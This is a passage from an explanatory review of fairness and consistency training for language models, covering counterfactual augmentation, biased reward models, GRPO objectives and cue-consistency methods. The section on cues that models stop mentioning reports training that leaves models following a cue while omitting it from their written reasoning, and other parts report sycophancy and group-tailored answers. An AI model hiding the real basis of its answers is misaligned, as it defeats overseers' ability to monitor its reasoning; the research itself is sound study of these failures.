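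Joshi and He tested whether real models behave this way. They sorted human edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on one type at a time, with 1,400 examples in each training set. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three types of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples only | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| With replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
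| With inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| With replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on replaced or inserted words improved performance on the same type of edit and hurt it on the other types. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because they cover a wider range of changes. On a set of yes/no reading questions, training on replaced words also transferred somewhat, raising accuracy on changed quantities from 61% to 71%. Training on pairs can therefore lead a model to neglect unedited features, but it doesn't always.

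The edits also strengthened a spurious correlation in the original data, where sentences containing "no" or "not" were more likely to be contradictions. On a test designed to make this shortcut fail, accuracy was 57.5% after training on unedited examples and 49.6% after training with edited ones.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, later called the neglect of unedited features "myopia" and worked out when it matters most. Let $E$, $U$ and $R$ be the squared lengths of the classifier's weights on edited robust features, unedited robust features and spurious features. The similarity to an ideal classifier, where 1 means the same direction, is

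$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + R/(E+U)}} \text{ without edited data,} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + U/E}} \text{ with it.}$$

If $E$, $U$ and $R$ are equal, the edited data lower the similarity from 0.82 to 0.71. If $E$ is three times $U$ and $R$ is twice $U$, they raise it from 0.82 to 0.87. This may explain why edited data help more in judging whether a review is positive, which often depends on a few words, than in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fan and colleagues added two training constraints to help models keep the unedited features. Average accuracy on out-of-distribution data rose by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

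These findings don't apply directly to fairness pairs, which keep the correct answer the same. When an edit flips the answer, the model learns to rely on the edited feature and can come to treat the unedited ones as irrelevant. Training on fairness pairs makes the model ignore the edited feature and puts no direct pressure on the others. In Joshi and He's terms, answer-flipping pairs correct a model that is not sensitive enough, while fairness pairs correct one that is too sensitive. A debiased hiring model is therefore unlikely to neglect qualifications merely because the pairs never vary them. Both kinds of training still cover only the edits someone thought to make.

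Developers can also combine the two kinds of pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on pairs of answers that differ in quality and on neutral pairs labelled as ties. The neutral pairs are needed because an edit that improves an answer may also change something irrelevant, such as its length, which the model could learn to reward.

### Guessed contexts and causal structure

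Even an edit of the right attribute can cover too few cases. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, consider a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. Whether the reviewer liked the product should make no difference. In their example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic:

| Reviewer | Tone if they like the product | Tone if they dislike it |
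|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Positive | Negative |
| Sarcastic | Neutral | Positive |

Someone asked to reverse the sentiment of a positive-sounding review will probably assume that a straightforward reviewer liked the product, and write a negative version. If likes and dislikes are equally common, this assumption is right 90% of the time. But if a sarcastic reviewer who disliked the product wrote the review, the correct counterfactual has a neutral tone. A classifier trained only on the more likely version learns to treat positive and negative tones alike, but may still treat a neutral tone differently.

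Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the context in this way never imposes a stronger invariance than considering all contexts, and sometimes imposes a weaker one. Their argument is theoretical, but the same problem could arise in hiring. A language model asked to rewrite a résumé for a Black applicant might always choose a historically Black college, and never a rural state college or a university in Lagos. Mouli and colleagues propose sampling from all the likely contexts instead.

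When good counterfactuals are unavailable, developers can penalise differences between groups in ordinary data instead. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the right penalty depends on how the data were generated. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to an attribute $Z$ if its output would be the same whatever value $Z$ had taken. This is close to counterfactual fairness, but $Z$ can be any feature that should not affect the prediction. They then work out what pattern such a predictor's outputs would show in data without pairs.

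In some tasks the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film determines what they write. An invariant predictor's output is then independent of $Z$ among texts with the same label. Suppose 70% of one group's reviews are positive, compared with 50% of another's. A perfect classifier will give the two groups different average scores, so penalizing that difference would make it worse, but penalizing differences between the groups separately within positive and negative reviews would not.

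In other tasks the text causes the label, as when readers decide whether a review is helpful. Suppose a good product makes reviews more favourable and also makes readers more likely to vote a review helpful. A favourable review can then get a "helpful" label with weaker content. Among reviews with that label, a predictor that looks only at content should therefore give favourable ones lower scores on average. A penalty on score differences within each label would wrongly discourage this, so the penalty should apply to the overall difference in average scores between favourable and unfavourable reviews. Veitch and colleagues report experiments in which choosing the wrong penalty hurts performance.

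Satisfying the right penalty still doesn't prove invariance, because differences between individual texts can cancel out within a group. But their theory does imply that, under certain conditions, the most accurate invariant predictor in the training domain is also the most accurate invariant predictor in a new one, provided that the causal structure is the same and only the association between $Z$ and the label has changed. This could apply to a move to an employer with a different history of discrimination, but not to a switch from yes/no answers to written feedback.

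### When transfer is more likely

There is good evidence that training on a wider range of edits helps a model generalize. Joshi and He increased the number of edit types while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, and accuracy on a different dataset rose. For fairness pairs, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) found in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* that a larger and more diverse list of identity words improved scores on a word-swap test. However, such a test is similar to the training pairs.

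*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) made edits more varied by searching millions of text excerpts for passages likely to have the opposite label, then having GPT-3 use words from those passages to edit the original example. Adding edited versions of 1,700 film reviews to the training data raised accuracy from 84.6% to 90.8% on short excerpts from other reviews, and from 75.3% to 78.1% on tweets. Edits written by people raised it to 88.2% and 75.8%. The automatic edits helped more even though about 40% of them had the wrong label.

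Simpler edits by GPT-3, made without the retrieved words, did about as well as human edits on these two tests. But they lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 64.4% on a test of whether a model wrongly infers that one sentence follows from another because they share words. The more varied edits raised it to 72.6%. *CoBA* (2025) extends the approach to several biases at once and reports better robustness on out-of-distribution data.

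Adding variety can make training less effective in some cases. When Gupta and colleagues placed training cues at four positions instead of one, the training also worked at the end of the prompt, but on Llama-3.1-8B it was only half as effective at the front. Most of the evidence for variety comes from edits that flip the label, in classifiers much smaller than current language models, so it supports the general idea better than it predicts how much variety would help a debiased assistant.

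Transfer from fairness pairs is most plausible when the edits vary names, colleges, activities and other signals both separately and together, in all the contexts and formats where the model will be used. Later training on biased targets can bring the bias back through any signal that remains.

Debiasing can still transfer to signals that the pairs never vary if the model processes all the signals in the same way. Suppose the hiring model first combines name and college into a single impression, $r = an + bc$, and then adds $vr$ to the score. With $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.4$ and $v = 1$, its scores are the same as before. The gap on name pairs is now $2va$, so training can close it by reducing either $v$ or $a$ to zero. Reducing $v$ to zero also removes the college's effect on the score, while reducing only $a$ to zero leaves that effect unchanged.

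Gradient descent with small steps ends between these extremes. It lowers both $v$ and $a$ while keeping $v^2 - a^2$ at its initial value of 0.64, so it stops at $a = 0$ and $v = 0.8$. The deployment gap is then $0.8 \times 0.4 \times 1.2 = 0.38$, a little less than the 0.48 in the original example. If the developer instead freezes $a$ and $b$ and trains only $v$ on the same name pairs, the gap falls to zero for every combination of name and college.

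## Training on demographic pairs: data augmentation and reward matching

Counterfactual data augmentation, a widely used method for language models, changes the text the model learns from, in the hope that more balanced text will produce a more even-handed model. Training in the linear example worked directly on the gap between the two sides of each pair, which this method never calculates.

### Swapping words in the training text

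A program uses a dictionary of paired words to make a swapped copy of every sentence that contains one of those words. For example, it copies "The engineer said he would review the code" and changes "he" to "she". Developers then fine-tune the model with its usual word-prediction objective, either on the originals and copies together or on the copies alone.

Even if nine in ten of the original sentences about engineers used "he", the combined text uses "he" and "she" equally often, so the model is less likely to associate the job with men. But the objective still scores each sentence separately. It doesn't penalise a model for treating Todd and Darnell differently, so any fall in the counterfactual gap is a by-product of the new word frequencies.

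Swaps often go wrong in real text. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, had one person check 100 sentences for each of three attributes. Simple swapping handled 40% of the sentences correctly for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. In a stricter version, a language model chose the replacement words and rejected results that no longer made sense. This raised the figures to 77%, 78% and 46%, but left only about 1,300 swapped sentences for age, compared with 18,000 from simple swapping. Writers use gendered pronouns in passing but seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it matters to the sentence.

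*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the copies more natural. It swaps the gendered words in news commentary, then has Llama-3-8B rephrase each sentence with more context. It then measures the uncertainty of the smaller model to be debiased about each new sentence's meaning, discards the most uncertain 30%, and fine-tunes the smaller model on the rest.

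They compared this with ordinary augmentation on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks of stereotyped sentences. Both measure how often a model favours the stereotyped version of a sentence, so 50% is ideal. The language score is how often the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

| Model and training | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
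| BERT, ordinary augmentation | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
| BERT, context-aware | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, ordinary augmentation | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, context-aware | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

The added context mainly repairs the damage that augmentation does to the model's language ability, and it reduces bias only a little further. On StereoSet, where a stereotype score of 50 indicates no bias, ordinary augmentation removed 14% of BERT's excess over 50, and the context-aware version removed 22%.

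Even this small advantage mostly disappeared on downstream tasks. Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned the debiased models again to classify biographies, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and rate how similar two sentences are. They then measured how the models' results differed between men and women. The context-aware version beat ordinary augmentation only for BERT on sentence similarity, and the two performed equally in all other cases. Görge and colleagues cite earlier research which similarly found that augmentation often hides a model's bias and has little effect once the model learns a new task.

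Görge and colleagues also included a control that most such studies lack, a model fine-tuned on the same kind of text without any swaps. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. RedditBias tests whether the model assigns stereotyped sentences a higher probability when they are about one group rather than another. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, and its ambiguous questions don't contain enough information for an answer. In the last two rows, the model completes sentences such as "The nurse is a…", and F or M marks the gender it produces too often.

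| Measure (ideal value) | Original | Unaltered text | Simple swaps | Stricter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias (0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| CrowS-Pairs (0.5) | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| BBQ, ambiguous (0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Stereotypically female jobs (0) | 0.21 F | 0.10 F | 0.35 F | 0.24 F |
| Stereotypically male jobs (0) | 0.29 M | 0.30 M | 0.14 F | 0.03 M |

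On the first three measures, fine-tuning on unaltered text reduced bias more than either kind of augmentation did. Without that control, the swaps would appear to have worked, since the RedditBias score fell from 4.75 to 1.55.

The swaps had their own effect on the job sentences, nearly balancing the stereotypically male jobs but skewing the stereotypically female ones further toward women. Görge and colleagues had made copies only for the under-represented group, so the extra sentences were all about women. The model learned to use words for women more often, whatever the job, instead of learning that gender is irrelevant to the job.

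### Judging answers one at a time

Preference training works on a model's answers instead of its training text. Allam (2024), in *BiasDPO*, wrote over 1,100 prompts, partly with GPT-4, and gave each one a biased and an unbiased answer. One prompt asks the model to fill in "he" or "she" for a nurse, and the unbiased answer is that the sentence doesn't say. For a prompt $x$ with unbiased answer $y_w$ and biased answer $y_l$, the basic loss is

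$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the unbiased answer becomes more likely relative to the biased one. Training with a variant of this loss raised the BBQ accuracy of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, from 50% to 65%.

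*BiasGRPO* replaces the fixed answers with reinforcement learning. Phi-2 writes four answers to each prompt, and a small reward model scores them for bias. Training on these scores cut the average toxicity of Phi-2's open-ended text from 0.029 to 0.014. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, every training method they tried made BBQ results worse. They suspect that too few of the training prompts resembled BBQ questions, which would make this a failure of transfer to a new format.

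The loss above uses only one prompt, as do the scores in *BiasGRPO*. Suppose a model gives a man a detailed comparison of three mortgages and a woman a friendly recommendation of one. Neither answer is offensive, and a judge who reads them separately may approve of both. The judge can see the unequal treatment only by comparing the two answers.

### Reward models that react to identity

Reward models have biases of their own, which can distort a comparison of the two answers by their rewards. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements of identity to the start of answers from an online legal advice forum. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B scored an answer that began "I am a woman" above the identical answer without it in 98.8% of cases. Its scores normally matched human preferences 79% of the time, but adding that sentence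 to the worse of two answers cut its accuracy by 18 percentage points.

The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on the forum data favoured women and Black people, whatever language model they started from. Those trained on a dataset of machine-written answers favoured answers with no statement of identity, and favoured "I am white" over "I am black".

Demir and colleagues looked for the same problem when identity appears in the prompt. They used Skywork, a widely available reward model, to score identical answers under both prompts in each pair. Answers scored higher under the white version in 69% of comparisons and under the male version in 74%, with an average advantage of about 0.24 points for each.

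This advantage has two parts, and only the second affects training. Answers that the language model had written for the white prompt scored 0.331 points higher under that prompt than under the Black prompt. Answers written for the Black prompt also scored higher under the white prompt, by 0.153 points. The average, 0.24, is a flat bonus for the white prompt. Half the difference, 0.09, is a bonus that each answer receives under the prompt it was written for. For gender, this second bonus is 0.15. The reward model therefore gives higher scores to answers tailored to the group in the prompt.

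The reinforcement learning method that Demir and colleagues use, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), removes the flat bonus. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and standardises their rewards,

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. Adding 0.24 to every reward raises $\bar r$ by the same amount, and $z_i$ does not change.

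Standardising does not prevent tailoring, however. Suppose a reward model gives a warm answer 6 points and a detailed answer 5 when the prompt mentions a woman, and does the reverse when it mentions a man. If half the sampled answers to each prompt are warm and half are detailed, the rewards for both prompts have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After standardising, warm answers get $+1$ and detailed ones $-1$ when the prompt mentions a woman, and the signs are reversed when it mentions a man. Training then makes the model warm towards women and detailed towards men, even though the average rewards were equal before standardising.

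One remedy is to retrain the reward model. Kumar and colleagues added three copies of each training example with random statements of identity, which greatly reduced the effect of such statements on the model's accuracy. Training on statements about race also reduced the effect for gender, and vice versa, but to a lesser degree.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, instead train the reward model under a constraint. Let $q_i$ be the average probability that the reward model ranks two answers to people in group $i$ as human judges did. The constraint keeps $|q_i - q_j|$ below a set tolerance for every pair of groups. They prove that a language model trained on such a reward model is fairer than one trained without the constraint. The proof covers transfer from the reward model to the language model, not to new kinds of prompt. Even their version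 of counterfactual fairness compares group averages, among people who share a characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age, so a reward model could satisfy it and still score the two sides of many individual pairs differently.

### Four ways to connect the two prompts

Demir and colleagues kept the biased reward model and changed how training uses it. They tested four objectives, each added to GRPO, on prompt pairs where the demographic group should make no difference. Below, $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts in a pair, $y$ and $y'$ are answers to them, and $r(x, y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ under prompt $x$.

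**Response matching** penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts at each point in an answer. This also discourages harmless differences, such as "his" in one answer and "her" in the other.

**Reward symmetrization** scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[r(x, y) + r(x', \tau(y))\right],$$

where $\tau$ swaps the demographic words in the answer so that it suits the other prompt. In the example above, warm and detailed answers would both average 5.5, and the incentive to tailor would vanish. But an answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other still beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

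**Reward expectation matching** compares how good the answers to the two prompts are on average. With $\mu$ and $\mu'$ as the expected rewards for answers to $x$ and $x'$, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2.$$

GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so Demir and colleagues turn this into a correction to the standardised rewards:

$$z_i - \alpha(\bar r_{-i} - \bar r')(r_i - \bar r_{-i}) \quad \text{for } x, \qquad z'_i + \alpha(\bar r - \bar r'_{-i})(r'_i - \bar r'_{-i}) \quad \text{for } x'.$$

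The subscript $-i$ means that the average leaves out answer $i$, so that the answer doesn't influence the gap estimate used to correct it. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and Demir and colleagues use 0.1.

Suppose the model writes four answers to each prompt. The answers for the man get rewards of 7, 7, 5 and 5, and those for the woman get 5, 5, 3 and 3. For an answer to the man with a reward of 7, the other three average 5.67, which is 1.67 above the woman's average of 4. The reward of 7 is 1.33 above the average of the other three. The correction is therefore $-0.1 \times 1.67 \times 1.33 = -0.22$.

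| Prompt | Reward | Standardised | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 7 | +1 | +0.78 |
| Man | 5 | −1 | −0.69 |
| Woman | 5 | +1 | +1.31 |
| Woman | 3 | −1 | −1.22 |

The man's better answers now score 1.47 above his worse ones instead of 2, and the woman's score 2.53 above hers, so the model improves faster on the woman's prompt, where it was behind. If the gap were several times larger, the correction would outweigh the standardised reward and train the model to give the man worse answers.

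This objective can penalize a model that treats both people identically. If the reward model adds 0.24 to every score under the man's prompt, $\mu$ and $\mu'$ differ, and training adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The objective can also fail to detect a real difference in treatment. In the earlier example, a model that is always warm to women and always detailed to men would earn 6 points under both prompts, so its loss would be zero.

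**Transformed reward expectation matching** avoids both problems by comparing the two sets of answers under the same prompt. It minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x, \tau(y'))]\bigr)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(x', y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x', \tau(y))]\bigr)^2.$$

A flat bonus for one prompt raises both terms inside a bracket equally, so it cancels. In the warm and detailed example, each bracket equals $6 - 5 = 1$, so the loss is 1 and training pushes the model to change. The loss still compares only average rewards, so it misses differences in advice that don't affect the reward model's scores.

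### Results on fixed choices and free text

Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 prompts that mention no people. The resulting model was not very helpful but treated the groups almost alike. They then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with each objective, and with none. This stage used only the pairs that call for the same response. Each run trained on three of the dataset's four parts and was tested on the remaining one.

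Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful and more biased. The resulting model had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a set of yes/no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and the lowest accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the Difference Awareness benchmark that require equal treatment. All four objectives reached a similar reward on prompts that mention no group and slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. After reward expectation matching, for example, the DiscrimEval gap was still far above that of the starting model.

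Three language models scored each free-text answer on whether its advice, tone and assumptions about the person's ability would stay the same for the other group, and on whether it commented on the person's identity without being asked. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on every criterion, and transformed reward expectation matching scored highest overall.

Response matching did well on the fixed-choice benchmarks but clearly trailed in free text. In one example, a user asks how to reach a long-term savings goal. The answer to a Black user recommends Black-led banks, churches and support groups, while the answer to a white user recommends investing and an employer's pension contributions. Yet the two prompts produced almost the same next-token probabilities on average.

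These findings are compatible because small differences add up over a long answer. Suppose the model could begin a remark about race at 200 points, and the chance that it does so at each is 1% under one prompt and 0% under the other. The chance of at least one such remark is then $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87%. The words after the remark may be equally likely under both prompts, so the average penalty stays small. A yes/no question has only one such point, so a model can pass it easily.

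The other objectives failed in different ways. After reward symmetrization, the model's answer to a man simply compared fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages, while its answer to a woman described fixed rates as the safer choice for women. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary earns a high reward under both prompts, so averaging doesn't discourage it. The remaining failures after transformed matching were mostly disclaimers and needless mentions of the group. When asked how to help a Black grandmother choose a Medicare plan, the model trained with transformed matching gave the usual advice, while the model trained with ordinary GRPO recommended "culturally competent" support and suggested searching for a Black Medicare navigator.

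Every trained model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO, showed less bias than the starting model on BBQ's ambiguous questions, so BBQ did not distinguish between the methods. A developer who relied on BBQ would have concluded that ordinary GRPO reduced bias, even though the model's free text had become more biased on every criterion.

The free-text scores have weaknesses too. Each judge saw only one answer and had to infer how the model would have treated the other group, so it could miss a difference between two answers that both look reasonable. Chance-corrected agreement between judges on these pairs was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect, although averaging over many answers reduces the noise. Demir and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ by testing transformed matching, partly on its judge score, which may give that objective a small advantage over the others.

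A further experiment, closer to how developers train assistants, mixed in pairs that call for different answers and prompts that mention no group. It applied either symmetrization or transformed matching only to the pairs that call for the same answer. Both methods still beat ordinary GRPO in free text, but the DiscrimEval gap grew to the same size under all three, so the benefit for yes/no decisions disappeared. Transformed matching was also less accurate than ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions where the groups should be treated differently, though its free-text answers to such prompts remained good.

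### Which shifts these experiments cover

The training used free text, so DiscrimEval and Difference Awareness test whether the debiasing holds when the answer format and task change. The reduction in bias partly carried over to them, at least when the model trained only on pairs that call for the same answer.

There is less evidence on whether debiasing holds when prompts signal demographics differently from the training pairs. The DiscrimEval prompts behind the reported results state race or gender explicitly, as the training pairs do. Names appear only in BBQ, which couldn't distinguish the methods. None of the tests used signals such as languages and hobbies, from which models guessed ethnicity and gender in a résumé study by Tan and colleagues.

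Demir and colleagues limited every benchmark to Black and white people and to women and men, so their results don't cover other groups. They also did not test long documents, larger models or models that reason at length before answering. A larger model might recognise more indirect signals of identity, or it might be better at telling when they are irrelevant.

Extending the best objective to indirect signals would take more than new pairs, because the swap $\tau$ follows a fixed list of words. It can turn "she" into "he" and leaves "Black Friday" alone, but it does not change names or implicit cues. If an answer praises an applicant for captaining a women's rowing team, $\tau$ can change it to a men's team, but it has no counterpart for a historically Black college or a Tamil language society. Demir and colleagues suggest that a language model could make more complex swaps, though it would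 need much more computation and might introduce demographic changes of its own.

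## Consistency training against irrelevant cues

The main methods of consistency training differ in what they make equal across the clean prompt and the prompt with a cue.

| Method | What it makes equal |
|---|---|
| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | The text of the response |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | The activations at each layer |
| Attention consistency training (AttCT) | How much each token draws on the others |
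| Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) | How often the model gives the cued answer |

### How the four methods work

Let $x$ be a question and $x'$ the same question with a cue added, such as "I believe the answer is B". In BCT, the original model answers the clean prompt $x$, and this response $y$ becomes the training target for the cued prompt $x'$. Fine-tuning minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}),$$

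where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token. The loss is low when the model, despite the cue, is likely to write the response it gave without it. This is the method that Chua and colleagues introduced and tested on GPT-3.5.

ACT works on the model's internal states instead. Irpan and colleagues first tried the idea without any training. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those it had computed on the clean prompts. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Overwriting a single layer gave 65%. ACT trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself, by minimising the average over layers $l$ and positions $t$ of

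$$\lVert h_{l,t}(x') - h^0_{l,t}(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is an activation of the model in training and $h^0$ the corresponding activation of the original model. Applying this loss to every position made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues apply it only to the text that both prompts share at the end. If the cue comes before the question, that includes the whole question. If the cue comes last, it includes little more than the markers that close the prompt.

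Gautam, Shah and colleagues introduced AttCT in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026). Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. For every token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and these weights add up to 1. AttCT penalises any difference between the weights on the clean and cued prompts, to keep a hint from drawing attention away from the question.

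RMCT uses reinforcement learning and looks only at the final answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many responses to each prompt. Let $p$ be the share of responses to $x'$ that choose the cued answer, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share of responses to $x$ that choose that same answer. Response $i$ to the cued prompt earns the reward

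$$r_i = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T_i - p),$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if the response chooses the cued answer and 0 otherwise.

If a model chooses the cued answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% of the time without it, a response with that answer gets a reward of $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and any other response gets $-0.35 \times (-0.4) = +0.14$, so training makes the cued answer less common. When the two rates are equal, every reward is zero. If the rate with the cue falls below 5%, the signs reverse and training raises it again. Demir and colleagues use the same form of correction in reward expectation matching, but with a reward score instead of a yes/no outcome. The method doesn't strictly need a clean prompt, because the target could be the average rate over several versions of a question, but Imran and colleagues tested it only with clean prompts as the reference.

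A model that completely ignores the cue minimises all four objectives. None of them takes into account whether the cue is right.

### Early results with BCT and ACT

Chua and colleagues trained a model only on prompts in which a user suggests an answer, and the effect on the eight other biases varied widely. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt was biased towards it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control is the model they fine-tuned on its own answers without cues.

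| Bias absent from training | Original | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer planted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Same question shown earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square that marks correct answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Examples that judge bets by their outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 |
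| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The average reduction on new biases was 37%, from 43 to 27, and the control accounts for 5 of those 16 points. Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern in which biases fell most. The effect of the black square fell by more than half, although it has little in common with a user's opinion. An argument for a wrong option remained almost as persuasive as before, perhaps because the model copies the argument's flawed steps instead of merely leaning towards an answer.

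The variety of the training cues seems to have mattered a lot. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion written by GPT-4, added a negated version, and varied where the cue appeared. With a single wording, the average reduction on new biases was only 20%, compared with 12% for the control.

Irpan and colleagues then compared BCT with ACT on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger commercial model. The two methods reduced sycophancy (agreement with a user's mistaken view) about equally well, and neither lowered accuracy on ordinary questions. But the test cue was again a user's suggested answer, so the experiment tested whether the training carries over to new questions but not whether it carries over to new kinds of cue.

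The best result for AttCT has the same limitation. Gautam and colleagues report that AttCT left 1.9% of the original bias on held-out prompts, averaged over five models. Gupta and colleagues examined the evaluation code and report that those prompts combine new questions with the cue wordings from training. The prompts are therefore in-distribution pairs in the sense used here.

Gautam and colleagues also tested the methods on a different problem, in which a user repeatedly rejects the model's answer until its replies resemble distress. In Gemma 3 27B, BCT almost eliminated these replies, while ACT and AttCT made them more frequent. Equalising internal states is therefore not always a deeper or safer fix than equalising text.

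### Cues that models stop mentioning

As a side effect, BCT can make bias harder to detect in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The target response comes from a prompt without a cue, so it doesn't mention one. Training on it makes the model less likely to mention the cue at all, even in a frank remark such as "the user thinks it's B, so I'll go with that". The model could learn to leave out the remark and still choose B.

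Imran and colleagues tested for this in Llama 3.1 8B, which they instructed to reason step by step, and GPT OSS 20B, which reasons by default. They trained both models with BCT and RMCT on a single cue, someone else's argument for a wrong option. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which is so hard that neither model answered more than a quarter of them correctly. They measured how often each of six cues switched a model's answer to the cued option.

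On the trained cue, BCT reduced switching more than RMCT did. On the five new cues, the two methods did equally well in Llama, but in GPT OSS only RMCT reduced switching on average. BCT failed there mainly because it made GPT OSS more susceptible to the only multi-turn cue, a wrong answer planted as the model's own earlier reply.

Imran and colleagues then counted how often the model's response mentioned the cue when the cue had switched its answer. BCT substantially reduced these mentions in both models, for the trained cue and on average for the new ones. A control with the same training but no cues stayed close to the original rate, so the drop comes from the consistency objective rather than fine-tuning in general. RMCT didn't significantly reduce mentions of any new cue, and in GPT OSS it increased them on average. But it reduced GPT OSS's mentions of the trained cue, so rewarding only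 the final answer doesn't fully protect the reasoning.

Training changes which cues still work, so the questions counted before and after it differ, and part of the drop might reflect that different mix. The count was also generous, since it included any text that would make no sense without the cue. For GPT-3.5, the rate was already low. Chua and colleagues found that it mentioned the user's suggestion in only 4% of the biased answers they checked before BCT, and in none after it.

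RMCT needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 256 responses to each. Its effect may be smaller than first reported. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the published procedure, switching on the trained cue fell from 65% to 36%, compared with 14% and 13% in two evaluations after the original run. On the new cues, it fell from 42% to 38%, compared with 32% after the original run. They suggest that the short training run or rounding of the model's weights could explain the difference.

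### All four methods on the same data

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues published the first comparison of all four methods on the same training questions. They had Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The training cue was a user's suggested answer, always placed before the question. They then tested questions that a model answered correctly without a cue, and measured how often a cue for a wrong option made it choose that option. The table gives these percentages, with an average over five new types of cue.

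| Model | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, new cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, new cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 | 55 | 56 | 42 |
| BCT | 12 | 42 | 35 | 42 |
| ACT | 24 | 48 | 24 | 33 |
| AttCT | 26 | 49 | 27 | 35 |
| RMCT | 9 | 28 | 4 | 19 |

Every method worked on the trained cue but less well on new ones. In Llama, ACT removed 57% of the effect of the trained cue but only 23% for new cues. BCT made most new cues less effective in Llama, but the rate for an argument in favour of a wrong option rose from 51% to 74%, so the average for new cues did not change.

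RMCT transferred best in both models, but the figures for Gemma overstate how well it did. After RMCT training, Gemma answered D to 54% of the questions that had no cue, and a model that keeps answering D will resist most cues for other letters. Once Gupta and colleagues allowed for this preference, RMCT was only slightly ahead of BCT in Gemma but kept a clear lead in Llama.

#### Correct cues

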